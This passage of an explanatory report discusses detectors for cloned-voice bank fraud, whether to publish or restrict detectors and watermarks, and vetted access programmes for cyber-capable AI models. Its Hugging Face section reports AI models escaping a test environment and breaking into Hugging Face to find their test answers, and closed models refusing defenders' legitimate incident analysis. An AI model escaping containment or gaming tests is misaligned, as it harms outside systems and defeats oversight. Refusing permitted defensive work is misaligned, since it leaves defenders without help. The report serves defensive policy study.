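The bank can also run the detector only on the types of calls where fraud is most common. Suppose that 5,000 of the million calls ask for an urgent transfer or a new payee, including 80 of the 100 frauds. The detector with the 1% false positive rate would then raise 76 true alarms and about 49 false ones, so 61% of its alarms would be real. But it would not screen the remaining calls, which include the other 20 frauds.

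A phone company has a harder job because it usually doesn't know what a call is about. If it screened 100 million calls a day, it would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them even with a false positive rate of 0.01%. It could reasonably warn the person answering a flagged call, but cutting the call off would be hard to defend.

### How much fraud a watermark detector can find

A watermark detector can have far fewer false alarms, but it has a different limit. Suppose that 30% of the fraudulent calls come from models that mark their output, and that 90% of those marks survive the journey to the bank. A perfect watermark detector then finds

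0.30 × 0.90 = 27%

of the fraud, or 27 of the 100 calls. It misses three calls whose marks were lost and 70 that never had one. Making the mark indestructible would add only three calls. If fraudsters moved away from marked models until these accounted for only 10% of the calls, the detector would find nine.

Using both kinds of detector catches more clones than using either alone. Suppose a generated-content detector catches 60% of clones from unfamiliar speech models, whether or not they carry a mark. Running both would catch the 27 calls with surviving marks and 60% of the other 73, or about 71 calls. The watermark detector adds about 11 calls that the other would miss, so it is worth including if it is inexpensive to run.

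Watermark detectors can still raise false alarms. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that one family of image watermark detectors wrongly flagged 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, and they advise checking for the specific message that a mark should contain. False alarms also add up when a bank checks for several developers' watermarks. If it ran 20 detectors on each call and each wrongly flagged a different 0.1% of genuine calls, the bank would flag 2% of them.

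A detector can correctly mark a voice as synthetic even when the call is not fraudulent. For example, a customer who has lost their voice to illness may phone the bank using a speech app.

### A checklist before buying

A bank or phone company should run these five checks with the alarm threshold it intends to use, and should not let the vendor adjust the threshold after seeing the results.

1. Test on local data. The bank should use recordings from its own phone lines, with its usual mix of landlines, mobiles and calling apps. For the fakes, staff who have agreed to it can have their voices cloned and played through the same lines. Some clips should have music or street noise in the background, since Chandra and colleagues found that music cut accuracy by 18% and ITPro reports that fraudsters may add sirens or crowd noise to seem convincing. The bank should also count the clips that the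 detector refuses to process. In the October results, Reality Defender's rejected 17% of the files, including everything shorter than 1.5 seconds. It also took longer to process a clip than to play it, which is too slow for a live call.

2. Measure the false positive rate on enough genuine calls. If a detector raises no false alarms in *n* independent calls, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To establish a rate of 0.01%, it therefore needs about 30,000 genuine calls without a single false alarm. The 2,262 genuine clips in the Podonos test could not show this even for a detector that got every one right. A bank can collect 30,000 calls by running the detector silently for a while, without acting on its alarms. Staff should investigate each alarm before counting it as false, because a few of the calls may turn out to be fraud.

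3. Report languages and accents separately. A good average can hide a detector that keeps flagging customers who speak Polish, or English with a strong Nigerian accent. By the same rule, 3,000 genuine calls from one group without a false alarm would show a rate below 0.1% for that group. The bank should also include older customers and people with speech impairments. If one group does much worse than the others, the bank should have the detector retrained or not use it on those calls.

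4. Include speech models that the detector has never met. The vendor should disclose which models it trained on, and the bank should test with others, including open-weight models released in the past few months and clips with the watermark turned off. Passing once isn't enough. The contract should allow a new test every quarter and whenever a popular voice cloner comes out, and should say how quickly the vendor must respond to a failure.

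5. Decide what staff do after an alarm. Asking a colleague to listen again is a poor second check. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people judged 71% of fake clips correctly and only 64% of genuine ones. Staff should pause the payment, end the call politely and ring the customer back on the number already on file. The State Bank of India gives the public similar advice about suspicious calls, according to Mint's *Cyber fraud alert* (2026). The bank should decide in advance who can release the payment and how long a customer may have to wait. Staff should also call back before any large urgent transfer when the detector stays silent, because silence may only mean that the fraudster used a newer model.

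## Choosing what to publish and what to restrict

A detector that passes these checks in March may fail them by June if fraudsters get a copy to practise on. Its maker therefore has to decide who may download it, who may only submit clips to it, and how much to reveal about how it works. Meta made different choices for different tools within a single programme.

### The Llama Defenders Program

Meta launched the Llama Defenders Program on 29 April 2025 at LlamaCon, an event for its Llama models (Infosecurity Magazine, *Meta Unveils New Advances in AI Security and Privacy Protection*, 2025). The programme offered partner organisations and developers tools that Meta described as "open, early-access, and closed".

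The main open tool was a document classifier that Meta already used internally. It reads a company's documents and gives each one a security label. The company can then set rules for each label, such as blocking people from copying the most sensitive files or sharing them outside the company, or excluding those files from what an AI assistant searches before it answers. Anyone can download the classifier from GitHub. Meta also released AutoPatchBench, which tests how well AI repairs flaws in code. It announced a second test, CyberSOC Eval, built with the security company CrowdStrike, which covers malware analysis and similar work.

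Meta gave its detectors for generated audio and audio watermarks only to partners, starting with Zendesk, Bell Canada and AT&T, though other organisations could request information. It didn't say whether these tools counted as early-access or closed.

Meta and its partners appear to have published no results. The programme's page, *Enabling AI Defenders*, calls the watermark detector's performance "industry leading" but gives no figures. In April 2026 the page described only Zendesk's use of the audio detector and didn't mention either phone company. Meta still listed the programme on its website in September 2026 but hasn't said whether a phone company ever ran the detectors on live calls.

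Meta's decision to publish the document classifier but restrict the audio detector makes sense, because a thief gains little from a copy of the classifier, while a fraudster could test fake audio against the detector. Meta was less cautious with Prompt Guard 2, which it published even though attackers can test hidden instructions against it. A plausible reason is that many small developers need a prompt guard, and Meta could not vet them all.

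### What defenders and attackers gain from a public detector

A public detector reaches organisations that would never get a partnership with Meta, such as a credit union or a local newspaper. Outsiders can also check whether it works. In July 2026 Reuters tested Meta's public detector for images from its Muse Image generator. Meta said the detector could recognise these images even after cropping. It recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% of them when Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size, according to the Reuters story in GDN Online. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

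Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a wider check in August, when the publication and the human rights group WITNESS tested 13 companies' tools. Seven companies seemed to have no public detector, and only one of the available detectors recognised every image from its own company's generator. Nobody outside the programme can run a similar test on Meta's audio detector, so a bank considering it has to rely on Meta or do all the testing itself.

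The cost of openness is what Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021), in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, call the detection dilemma: the more people can use a detector, the more easily attackers can get around it. Suppose a detector catches a share *c* of fakes, and a fraudster keeps submitting slightly altered versions of one clip. If each version has an independent chance of passing, the average number of attempts needed is

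1 / (1 − *c*)

A fraudster needs an average of 1,000 attempts to get past a detector that catches 99.9% of them, and ten to get past one that catches 90%. A fraudster who can see the detector's score needs fewer, because they can tell after each attempt which changes helped.

Publishing a detector's weights makes evasion easier still. An attacker can calculate which small changes to a clip will lower its score, or train a speech model to produce clips that pass. Leibowicz and colleagues imagine a researcher who trains a generator to evade every public detector, a student who adds it to a free video editor, and a school bully who uses the editor without understanding any of it. With open-weight speech models, this would take fewer steps. One skilled person could fine-tune a voice cloner to get past a bank's detector and post it, and everyone who downloaded it would get past the detector too.

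Keeping a weak detector secret doesn't make it more accurate, however. In Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, a video competition that ended in 2020, the entry that did best on Facebook's own test clips was about 83% accurate. On clips from real users, its accuracy fell to about 57% and it ranked 905th. The winner was only about 65% accurate on those clips, although nobody had made them to fool the entries.

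### SynthID Detector and Meta's Seal tools

Google's SynthID hides a watermark in images, video, audio and text. By October 2026 it had marked more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio, according to iAfrica's *Google Opens SynthID Detector Globally*. Google launched a web version of the detector in May 2025 for journalists and researchers on a waiting list, and opened it to everyone in October 2026. Google's *SynthID Detector* announced that the verification company GetReal Security would also be able to detect the watermark. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says the detector also recognises content from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow.

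Users of Google's SynthID detection website must log in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account, and they see only whether the detector found a watermark. Engadget's *How to use Google's SynthID AI detection website* reports a limit of about ten checks a day. A Google spokesperson said the limit is meant to stop people from using the results to work out how to remove the watermark. Google's Gemini app also limits audio checks to ten files and three hours of sound in 24 hours, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*.

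A limit like this protects a good detector much better than a mediocre one. With ten attempts and the same assumption of independence, the chance that at least one version passes is

1 − *c*^10

A fraudster who gets ten attempts a day with one account has about a 1% chance of getting at least one altered clip past a detector that catches 99.9% of them, but a 65% chance if it catches 90%. With 50 accounts, the fraudster gets 500 attempts a day, so the operator also has to make accounts hard to create in bulk and watch for groups of accounts testing similar clips.

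The same quota makes the public site useless for screening a bank's calls, so the bank would need a separate arrangement. Even then, it would find only the watermarks of participating companies. Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public* reports that this limit is noted on the site.

Meta Seal, a family of watermarking tools that includes AudioSeal, is much more open. Meta publishes the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. A bank can run the detector on every call without sending recordings to Meta, and researchers can attack it freely. Meta does so itself with WMForger, a method for forging watermarks. But a fraudster can also download the detector and test as many clips as they like without anyone noticing.

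For its own products, Meta chose an approach closer to Google's. Engadget's *Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video* reports that Content Seal, the watermark in Muse Image, is proprietary, although Meta had released earlier versions openly. The public can check images on a website, which also has a daily limit.

| | SynthID Detector | Meta Seal | Llama audio detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
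| Who can use it | Anyone with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account | Anyone | Partners that Meta accepts |
| What they get | An answer on whether the mark is there | Weights and code | Detectors for use in their own systems |
| Limit on tests | About ten a day | None | Not public |
| Can outsiders check it? | Yes, a few files at a time | Yes, thoroughly | No |
| Can attackers practise on it? | Slowly, unless they have many accounts | Without limit | Only through a partner's system or a leaked copy |
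| Can a bank screen calls with it? | Not with the public quota | Yes, for the marks it covers | Yes, if Meta accepts the bank |

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains Google's caution. Attackers have the fewest opportunities when a company keeps the programs that add and detect the mark to itself. They have more when customers can use the marking program, because a customer can compare the same image with and without the mark. Publishing either program gives attackers still more opportunities, and they can practise on an open version to prepare attacks on private ones from the same family. Meta's open tools could pose this risk to Content Seal, depending on how much the two have in common.

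Companies have been more willing to open watermark detectors to the public than to open generated-content detectors. NVIDIA's detector for AI-generated video, which needs no watermark, is for broadcasters, news agencies and content moderators, according to EBU Spotlight (2026). But anyone can test a clip on it through NVIDIA's public demo.

### Kerckhoffs's principle, and what to keep secret

Many security experts distrust any protection that depends on secrecy. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military system "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble", as translated by Hall, Mundahl and Park in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025). In modern terms, everything about a cipher except the key may be public. An army can replace a stolen key in minutes but may need years to replace a cipher.

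Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system makes an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on secrecy. A flaw still exists when nobody has published it, and designers who keep outsiders away lose the people who might have reported it. Hall and colleagues also cite security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that openness helps only if people study the code and developers fix problems promptly.

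The principle fits a watermark with a secret key. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) describes one for text, called KeyedLex, in which everything is public except one number, the seed. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a score, *ℓ*. KeyedLex raises the score of each token on a secret list by a fixed amount, *δ*:

new score = *ℓ* + *δ* if the token is on the list, and *ℓ* if it isn't

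KeyedLex has several lists, all generated from the seed, and the grammar of the previous sentence determines which one applies. An attacker can tell when the list changes but has to learn its contents from marked text. The detector scores each sentence against every list, then ignores the lowest-scoring sentences because an attacker usually rewrites only some of the text. If the seed leaks, the developer can choose another, but the detector will still need the old one for text already in circulation.

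A generated-content detector has no such key. Its maker can publish the design and keep the trained weights private, which Leibowicz and colleagues say may make the detector much harder to get around, because an attacker must find the data and computing power to train a copy. The weights then work a little like a key, but a poor one, because replacing them means collecting new data and training again. Gowal and colleagues also note that inputs which fool one model often fool another, so fraudsters can practise on a copy they trained themselves.

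AudioSeal has a similar weakness. *Position* (2026), on watermarks for 3D scenes, argues that a trained watermark without a key amounts to "security by obscurity", because its security depends on the detector staying secret. Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason to add a key to such a watermark, but not to publish its detector before it has one.

Whether secrecy helps also depends on how easily attackers can experiment. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises a 2004 article by the legal scholar Peter Swire on why programmers favour disclosure and soldiers favour secrecy. Swire argued that secrecy works well against a first attack but badly against attackers who can easily probe a defence again and again. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a comment on the article, adds that secrecy makes more sense when probing is impossible, difficult or pointless.

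A fraudster who tests cloned voices by calling a bank spends several minutes on each attempt and may alert the bank. The bank can accidentally make testing easier if it cuts off every flagged call within seconds, because the fraudster then learns exactly which clips fail. Ending flagged calls politely and then calling back reveals less, especially if the bank also calls back about large transfers that the detector didn't flag.

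Swire thought disclosure helps most when there are many defenders and no way to inform them without also informing attackers. A regulator can contact every bank in a country privately, so a restricted detector is practical for banks. Nobody can privately contact every small firm whose bookkeeper might get a call faking the director's voice, so those firms need a public tool, even if it is weaker.

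A vendor can therefore publish a detector's test methods and its error rates by language and type of phone line, and let independent testers use the detector under supervision. It should withhold the weights, the exact scores and the list of speech models the detector misses from the public, though a bank that buys the detector needs that list. The bank should also assume that the detector will eventually leak. The bank's call-backs would pass Kerckhoffs's test, because a fraudster who knows how they work is still not the person who answers the phone.

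### Watermarks that anyone can check

Anyone who can run the KeyedLex detector has the secret lists and could use them to forge the mark. Digital signatures avoid this problem with two keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes the equivalent for watermarks, called an asymmetric or public watermark. Anyone with the detector can look for the mark, but only the holder of the private key can add or remove it. In a related method, zero-knowledge detection, one party proves through an exchange of messages that the mark is there, without revealing anything that would help remove it.

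Protection against watermark forgery could matter to a bank in a dispute. A customer might order a transfer by phone, regret it, and claim that a voice clone made the request. To support the claim, they might add a speech company's watermark to their own recording of the call. If the watermark were asymmetric, they would need the company's private key to do this.

Preventing removal is much harder. An attacker can damage a watermark without a key, and can use a public detector to check when the damage is sufficient. Gowal and colleagues consider removal so easy when the detector's weights are public that they think it is more useful to work on preventing forgery. They suggest using a private key to choose the message hidden in the watermark, so that a forger can't easily produce a valid one.

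If a model marks its own speech, publishing its weights also publishes whatever it uses to make the mark, so the developer can't keep that ability private. Asymmetric watermarks are therefore better suited to speech generated on a company's own servers. They might also suit genuine recordings. If a bank marked its recorded announcements, a fraudster would have reason to forge the mark but not to remove it, and forging it would require the private key.

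### Publishing a detector later

A maker can also restrict a detector at first and publish it once it has been in use for a while. This is especially sensible for watermarks because, as Gowal and colleagues point out, a developer can update a detector at any time but can't change the marks in clips already in circulation. If attackers find a weakness in the mark itself, the older clips will still have that weakness, so it is better for a small group of testers to find it before a public release.

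The maker of a detector for generated content could give each new version to banks and phone companies and publish the previous one. Leibowicz and colleagues propose something similar, in which a few trusted organizations get the strongest detectors and a wider group can use weaker ones through a monitored service that limits queries. The published version would still catch careless fraudsters. But if the new version is only the old one with a little more training, fraudsters who practise evading the public version will also get better at evading the new one.

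### When wider coverage makes up for a lower catch rate

A simple calculation shows how much accuracy a maker can afford to lose by publishing. Suppose that a restricted detector covers 20% of the targets, fraudsters attack all targets equally often, and the detector catches 90% of the attempts it sees. It stops

0.20 × 0.90 = 18%

of all attempts. A public detector covers 70% of the targets and catches a share *c*. It does better if

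0.70 × *c* > 0.18, or *c* > 0.257

The public detector stops more attempts than the restricted one unless its catch rate falls below about 26%. At a 60% catch rate, it would stop 42% of attempts, more than twice as many as the restricted one.

These numbers favour publication, but modest changes in the assumptions move the break-even point a long way.

| Assumption | Restricted detector stops | Break-even catch rate for the public one |
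|---|---|---|
| Every target matters equally | 18% of attempts | 26% |
| The restricted detector covers 60% of the money at risk, and the public one covers 90% | 54% of losses | 60% |
| Half the fraudsters who would have attacked users of the public detector choose unprotected targets instead, while users of the restricted one stay secret | 18% of attempts | 51% |

The middle row is realistic if the largest banks get the restricted detector. Publishing could then stop more frauds but increase the money lost. But a small loss can ruin a household, so money isn't a perfect measure either.

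The catch rate also depends on how many fraudsters test their clips against the detector first. If the public detector still catches 90% of clips from people who don't test and none from people who do, publishing it is the better choice as long as fewer than 71% of attempts come from people who test. Most fraudsters may not test their clips today, but a derivative model tuned to pass the detector would let many of them evade it at once, without any effort on their part.

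Maintenance matters just as much. Suppose the public detector starts at 80% and falls steadily to zero over eight months as fraudsters adapt. If nobody updates it, its average over the year is 27%, barely above the first break-even point. If its maker retrains it every four months, restoring it to 80% each time, the average is 60%. A maker who can't pay for retraining therefore has a much weaker case for publishing.

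The calculation also leaves out false alarms. With equal call volumes and the same false positive rate, the public detector would wrongly flag three and a half times as many genuine calls, many of them at organisations with nobody to investigate. Some of these organisations would probably switch it off, so real coverage would be below 70%.

A change that stops more attempts overall can also leave some organisations worse off. A public detector with a 30% catch rate would stop 21% of all attempts, slightly more than the restricted one. But the organisations that used to have the restricted detector would go from catching 90% to catching 30%, and they might reasonably refuse to help pay for the public one.

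The maker can avoid this by keeping the strong detector for the original 20% of targets and giving a separate public one to the other 50%. If the public one catches 30%, the two together stop

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 33%

of attempts. Even if practice on the public detector cut the strong one's catch rate to 60%, the total would be 27%, still better than either detector alone. The maker would have to maintain two detectors, and someone would have to decide which organisations get the better one.

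## Choosing which defenders get access, and checking them

Whoever builds two detectors has to decide which organisations get the better one. Developers face the same choice with models that are unusually good at breaking into software. Anthropic and OpenAI use vetted access, which means they check who an applicant is and what the applicant wants to do before providing a more capable model or relaxing the safeguards on an ordinary one. Both companies keep these models' weights private, so an open-weight developer can copy only part of this method.

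### Project Glasswing and its successor

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let defenders use Claude Mythos Preview, which it was unwilling to release publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

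In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. It estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The phone company BT was the first British firm to join publicly (Hale, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*, 2026).

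On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams fewer restrictions on its public models but no access to Mythos. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing members are moving to the most permissive of three new tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the rules:

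| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

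All three tiers include the newest Mythos models. The US government helps Anthropic review every application for the Specialized tier. Running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organisation for that tier, and Anthropic expects most such operators to use the Defense tier.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes the programme's aim as reducing the obstacles that safeguards create for defenders while still preventing malicious use. In April, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

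The programme is now called Daybreak and has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on some general models for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research, and individuals can't apply for it.

The two tiers differ most on offensive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% under Red. Blue therefore helps very little with this kind of work, though many defenders never need to do it.

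OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, even more tightly. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them new. OpenAI gave it to a few approved Red customers first and said the others would get it within weeks, but its current rules still require separate approval. For Blue members, OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, one of its newest general models.

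### From application to removal

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the steps the bank in the earlier examples would take to join Daybreak. The bank fills in a form, and the identity-checking company Persona asks it to verify the business. OpenAI then makes its own checks and decides which tier the bank may use. Access begins only when the bank's administrator turns it on for particular staff or a particular project. Red customers must also use single sign-on, and by default GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from approved network addresses.

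An individual who wants Blue needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie.

Anthropic asks for more evidence when the work is more dangerous. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can still apply for the Red Team tier if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, publishes information about its services and shows evidence of a recent job. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This matters because Anthropic can see what a member asks the model to do but often can't tell whether the system's owner agreed to it.

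Daybreak members may work only on systems they own or have permission to test. Anthropic bans extortion, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks (attempts to knock a service offline) in every tier. Both companies require separate approval before a security firm can use its access to serve clients.

Anthropic keeps members' data to look for misuse, although organisations with an existing exemption can avoid this for internal work. OpenAI also monitors use, and admission to Daybreak doesn't exempt a member from data retention. A bank should settle the retention terms before joining, because an investigation may involve passwords, private code or customer records.

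Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that breaks its policies. An individual in Daybreak can lose access by turning off the required account security, and turning it back on doesn't automatically restore access. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed some individual Blue members because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but didn't promise to readmit them.

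Governments can interrupt access as well. In June the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak in Fable, according to Fortune (2026). A hospital or bank that relies on vetted access needs a backup tool, even if it follows every rule.

### What an open-weight developer can copy

Until it publishes the weights, an open-weight developer can do everything described above. Z.AI, for example, at first admitted only selected partners to GLM-5.3.

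Once the weights are public, an applicant the developer rejected can download the same model and remove its refusals by fine-tuning. Axios reports that Z.AI acknowledged this loss of control when it announced GLM-5.3.

After releasing the weights, the developer can no longer use vetting to control who has the model, but it can still vet customers of its own hosted service. This is useful if the model needs expensive hardware, because a rejected customer then has to buy the hardware or find a less careful host.

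A developer who gives partners early access should let them use the model through an interface and keep the weights file to itself. If each partner has a chance *p* of letting an attacker in during a year, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* partners does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose each partner independently has a 0.1% chance of a security breach. The chance of at least one breach is then about 5% with 50 partners, 18% with 200, and 99% with 5,000. If an attacker gets into an account on a hosted service, the developer can close the account and examine the logs. But if a partner given early access leaks the model's weights, the model has in effect been published.

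Some of the vetting remains useful after release. When the developer learns of a flaw, it can privately warn the contacts it has already vetted at banks and software projects. It can also keep restricting access to separate defender tools, as Meta does in the Llama Defenders Program.

### The dispute over who should be admitted

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that when AI companies or governments choose which defenders get access, they reward large, well-known firms, which can afford lawyers and lobbyists. Many of the defenders OpenAI chose for GPT-5.5-Cyber were also on Anthropic's list. Attackers, meanwhile, can use open-weight models without waiting for anyone's approval. The institute wants access to depend on the market.

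Its evidence that attackers already have comparable tools comes from Aisle, a company that fixes software flaws. Aisle showed eight cheap open-weight models the code containing one of Mythos Preview's best-known discoveries, and all eight found the flaw. But finding a flaw in a relevant piece of code is much easier than searching an entire operating system for one. Most open-weight models also did badly in Anthropic's harder test of exploiting flaws. Glasswing's early members probably had something most attackers lacked, so Anthropic has reason to be careful and the organisations it left out have reason to complain.

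The charge of favouring large firms was fair in April. There was a good reason for the choice, since a repair by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation protects many people who never applied for access, but it doesn't help a hospital with a flaw in its own network. Anthropic's Defense tier now accepts individuals and smaller organisations, which answers part of the complaint.

OpenAI also objected to selection in April, a week after Glasswing began, saying it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", in a statement quoted by The Standard. It proposed verifying users through more automated and objective methods. Anthropic's own estimate supports the claim that central selection is impractical. In June it said hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, far more than a company could choose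 one by one.

But OpenAI still decides who gets access. It doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, approval isn't automatic, and it gave GPT-6 Cyber to a handful of customers first. The two companies now run fairly similar programmes, with quick checks for ordinary defensive work and closer review for offensive work. This seems sensible, because someone investigating malware shouldn't have to meet the same standard as someone attacking a power grid's controls.

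In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, written soon after Z.AI released GLM-5.2, the security researcher Joshua Saxe criticised the emphasis on restricting access. He wrote that attackers who used closed models had to worry that the provider's logs would expose their methods and targets, but they could run GLM-5.2 privately on eight data-centre processors. Defenders, meanwhile, couldn't use Mythos, which ran on servers where its developer could watch for abuse. Saxe wanted the best models to reach many more defenders and security vendors, even if some attackers also got access.

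Saxe is right that restricting a monitored model does little to stop someone from using an unmonitored one. But logs are more useful when the provider knows who owns the account. Saxe's argument is therefore a better reason to admit far more defenders, and faster, than to abandon identity checks.

Anthropic answers its critics mainly by pointing to the flaws that the selected defenders found. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports more than 10,000 serious flaws after about a month. By October, according to Claims Journal, the count was at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, found by partners between April and July, plus 5,500 from Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software. More than 33,000 of the total had been rated critical or high.

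The chosen organisations made good use of their access, but these numbers don't show whether others would have done the same. Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone fixes it. By May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported, and some asked the company to slow down.

The gap was still large in November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports an analysis of Anthropic's public register by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. The register contained 5,276 confirmed, distinct flaws, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. It covers open-source scanning, so it leaves out repairs that partners made to their own code, and Anthropic has said that the register misses some patches published without an advisory. Even so, Garrity found only 15 additional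 fixes since September.

Companies repair their own code much faster. Customers used Anthropic's generally available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies not having to work through volunteers. Anyone running a programme to make software safer should therefore ask who can repair flaws as well as who can find them.

### What happened at Hugging Face

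The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 has become a standard example in this dispute. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines, and the attacker then collected passwords and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's own AI tools detected the break-in.

After closed models refused much of the analysis, the team switched to GLM-5.2 and finished in hours work that usually takes days. The team ran the model on its own computers, which also kept the attack data and stolen passwords in-house. Fortune (2026) later identified the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

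The attacker was an AI system that OpenAI was testing. According to OpenAI's account, reported by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their tests.

The case shows that safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders during an emergency, and that an open-weight model can be good enough to use instead. Many defenders besides Hugging Face were facing high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

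David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, cited the case as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models will do. Hugging Face, however, said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose and test, before an incident, a model they can run themselves.

That advice is sound, but the case doesn't settle the dispute over access. Hugging Face needed a model that would accept its request, and verified access to a closed model might also have met that need. Anthropic's Defense tier now covers incident response, but its two-day target for decisions is too slow for a company that applies during an attack. The attacking models were closed, so the case also isn't an example of an open-weight model helping an attacker.

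The Hugging Face case also does not show that most defenders could do the same. Hugging Face employs AI engineers and had the hardware to run a large model, while a small hospital has neither. The company also has a commercial interest in open-weight models, though it gives a detailed account and concedes that safeguards have value.

### Choosing between a bank, a hospital and a maintainer

A selection programme could judge applicants on four criteria: how much harm an applicant's failure would cause, whether it can act on what the model finds, how many others its work protects, and how well it protects its own systems. Existing programmes apply parts of these criteria. Glasswing considered potential harm, OpenAI considers whether an applicant can strengthen security more widely, and both companies set rules for account security.

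An organisation that can't fix flaws gains little from a list of them, however much harm its failure would cause. Poor security should affect what kind of access an applicant gets, but it shouldn't rule them out, because applicants with poor security often need the most protection. The table applies the criteria to a typical applicant of each kind.

| | National bank | Rural hospital | Volunteer software maintainer |
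|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if it fails | Millions of people may be unable to pay or be paid | Patients may have to travel far for emergency care | Attackers may get into every system that uses the software |
| Ability to act | High, with its own security staff | Low, with few technical staff and software that vendors control | Knows the code well but has little time |
| Reach to others | Moderate, mainly customers and other banks | Low outside its area | Very high if the software is widely used |
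| Security of its own systems | Usually strong | Often weak | Depends on one person's accounts and computer |
| Suitable access | Direct | Through a security firm or software vendor | Direct, with help checking reports and writing fixes |

The national bank is the easiest to admit. It should start with Anthropic's Defense tier or Daybreak Blue and seek a higher tier only for staff who carry out test attacks. Access can help against fraud as well as software flaws. At one Glasswing bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. The national bank should share what it learns with smaller banks, since it got in early mainly because of its size.

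If access were limited to organizations where an attack could affect 100 million people, a rural hospital would not qualify, although losing it for a week could kill someone. Giving the hospital a powerful model would probably achieve little, because somebody would have to run the model, judge its findings and persuade the makers of the hospital's software to fix the flaws. Those makers should get direct access, because their fixes reach every hospital they supply.

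For its own network, the hospital could hire a security firm. Anthropic lets approved firms use Claude for this work and give clients finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed, so the client never uses the model. OpenAI's partners can build its models into their own products and services, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. If a programme admits only the firm, the hospital still needs money for the firm's fee, which a government or a larger hospital group could cover.

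Volunteer maintainers deserve higher priority for access than their budgets or job titles would suggest. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, for example, a security library used by billions of devices. A maintainer of software like that can apply to Anthropic's Defense tier or Daybreak Blue as an individual. The security key is important for maintainers because someone who takes over a maintainer's account could send malicious code to everyone who uses the software.

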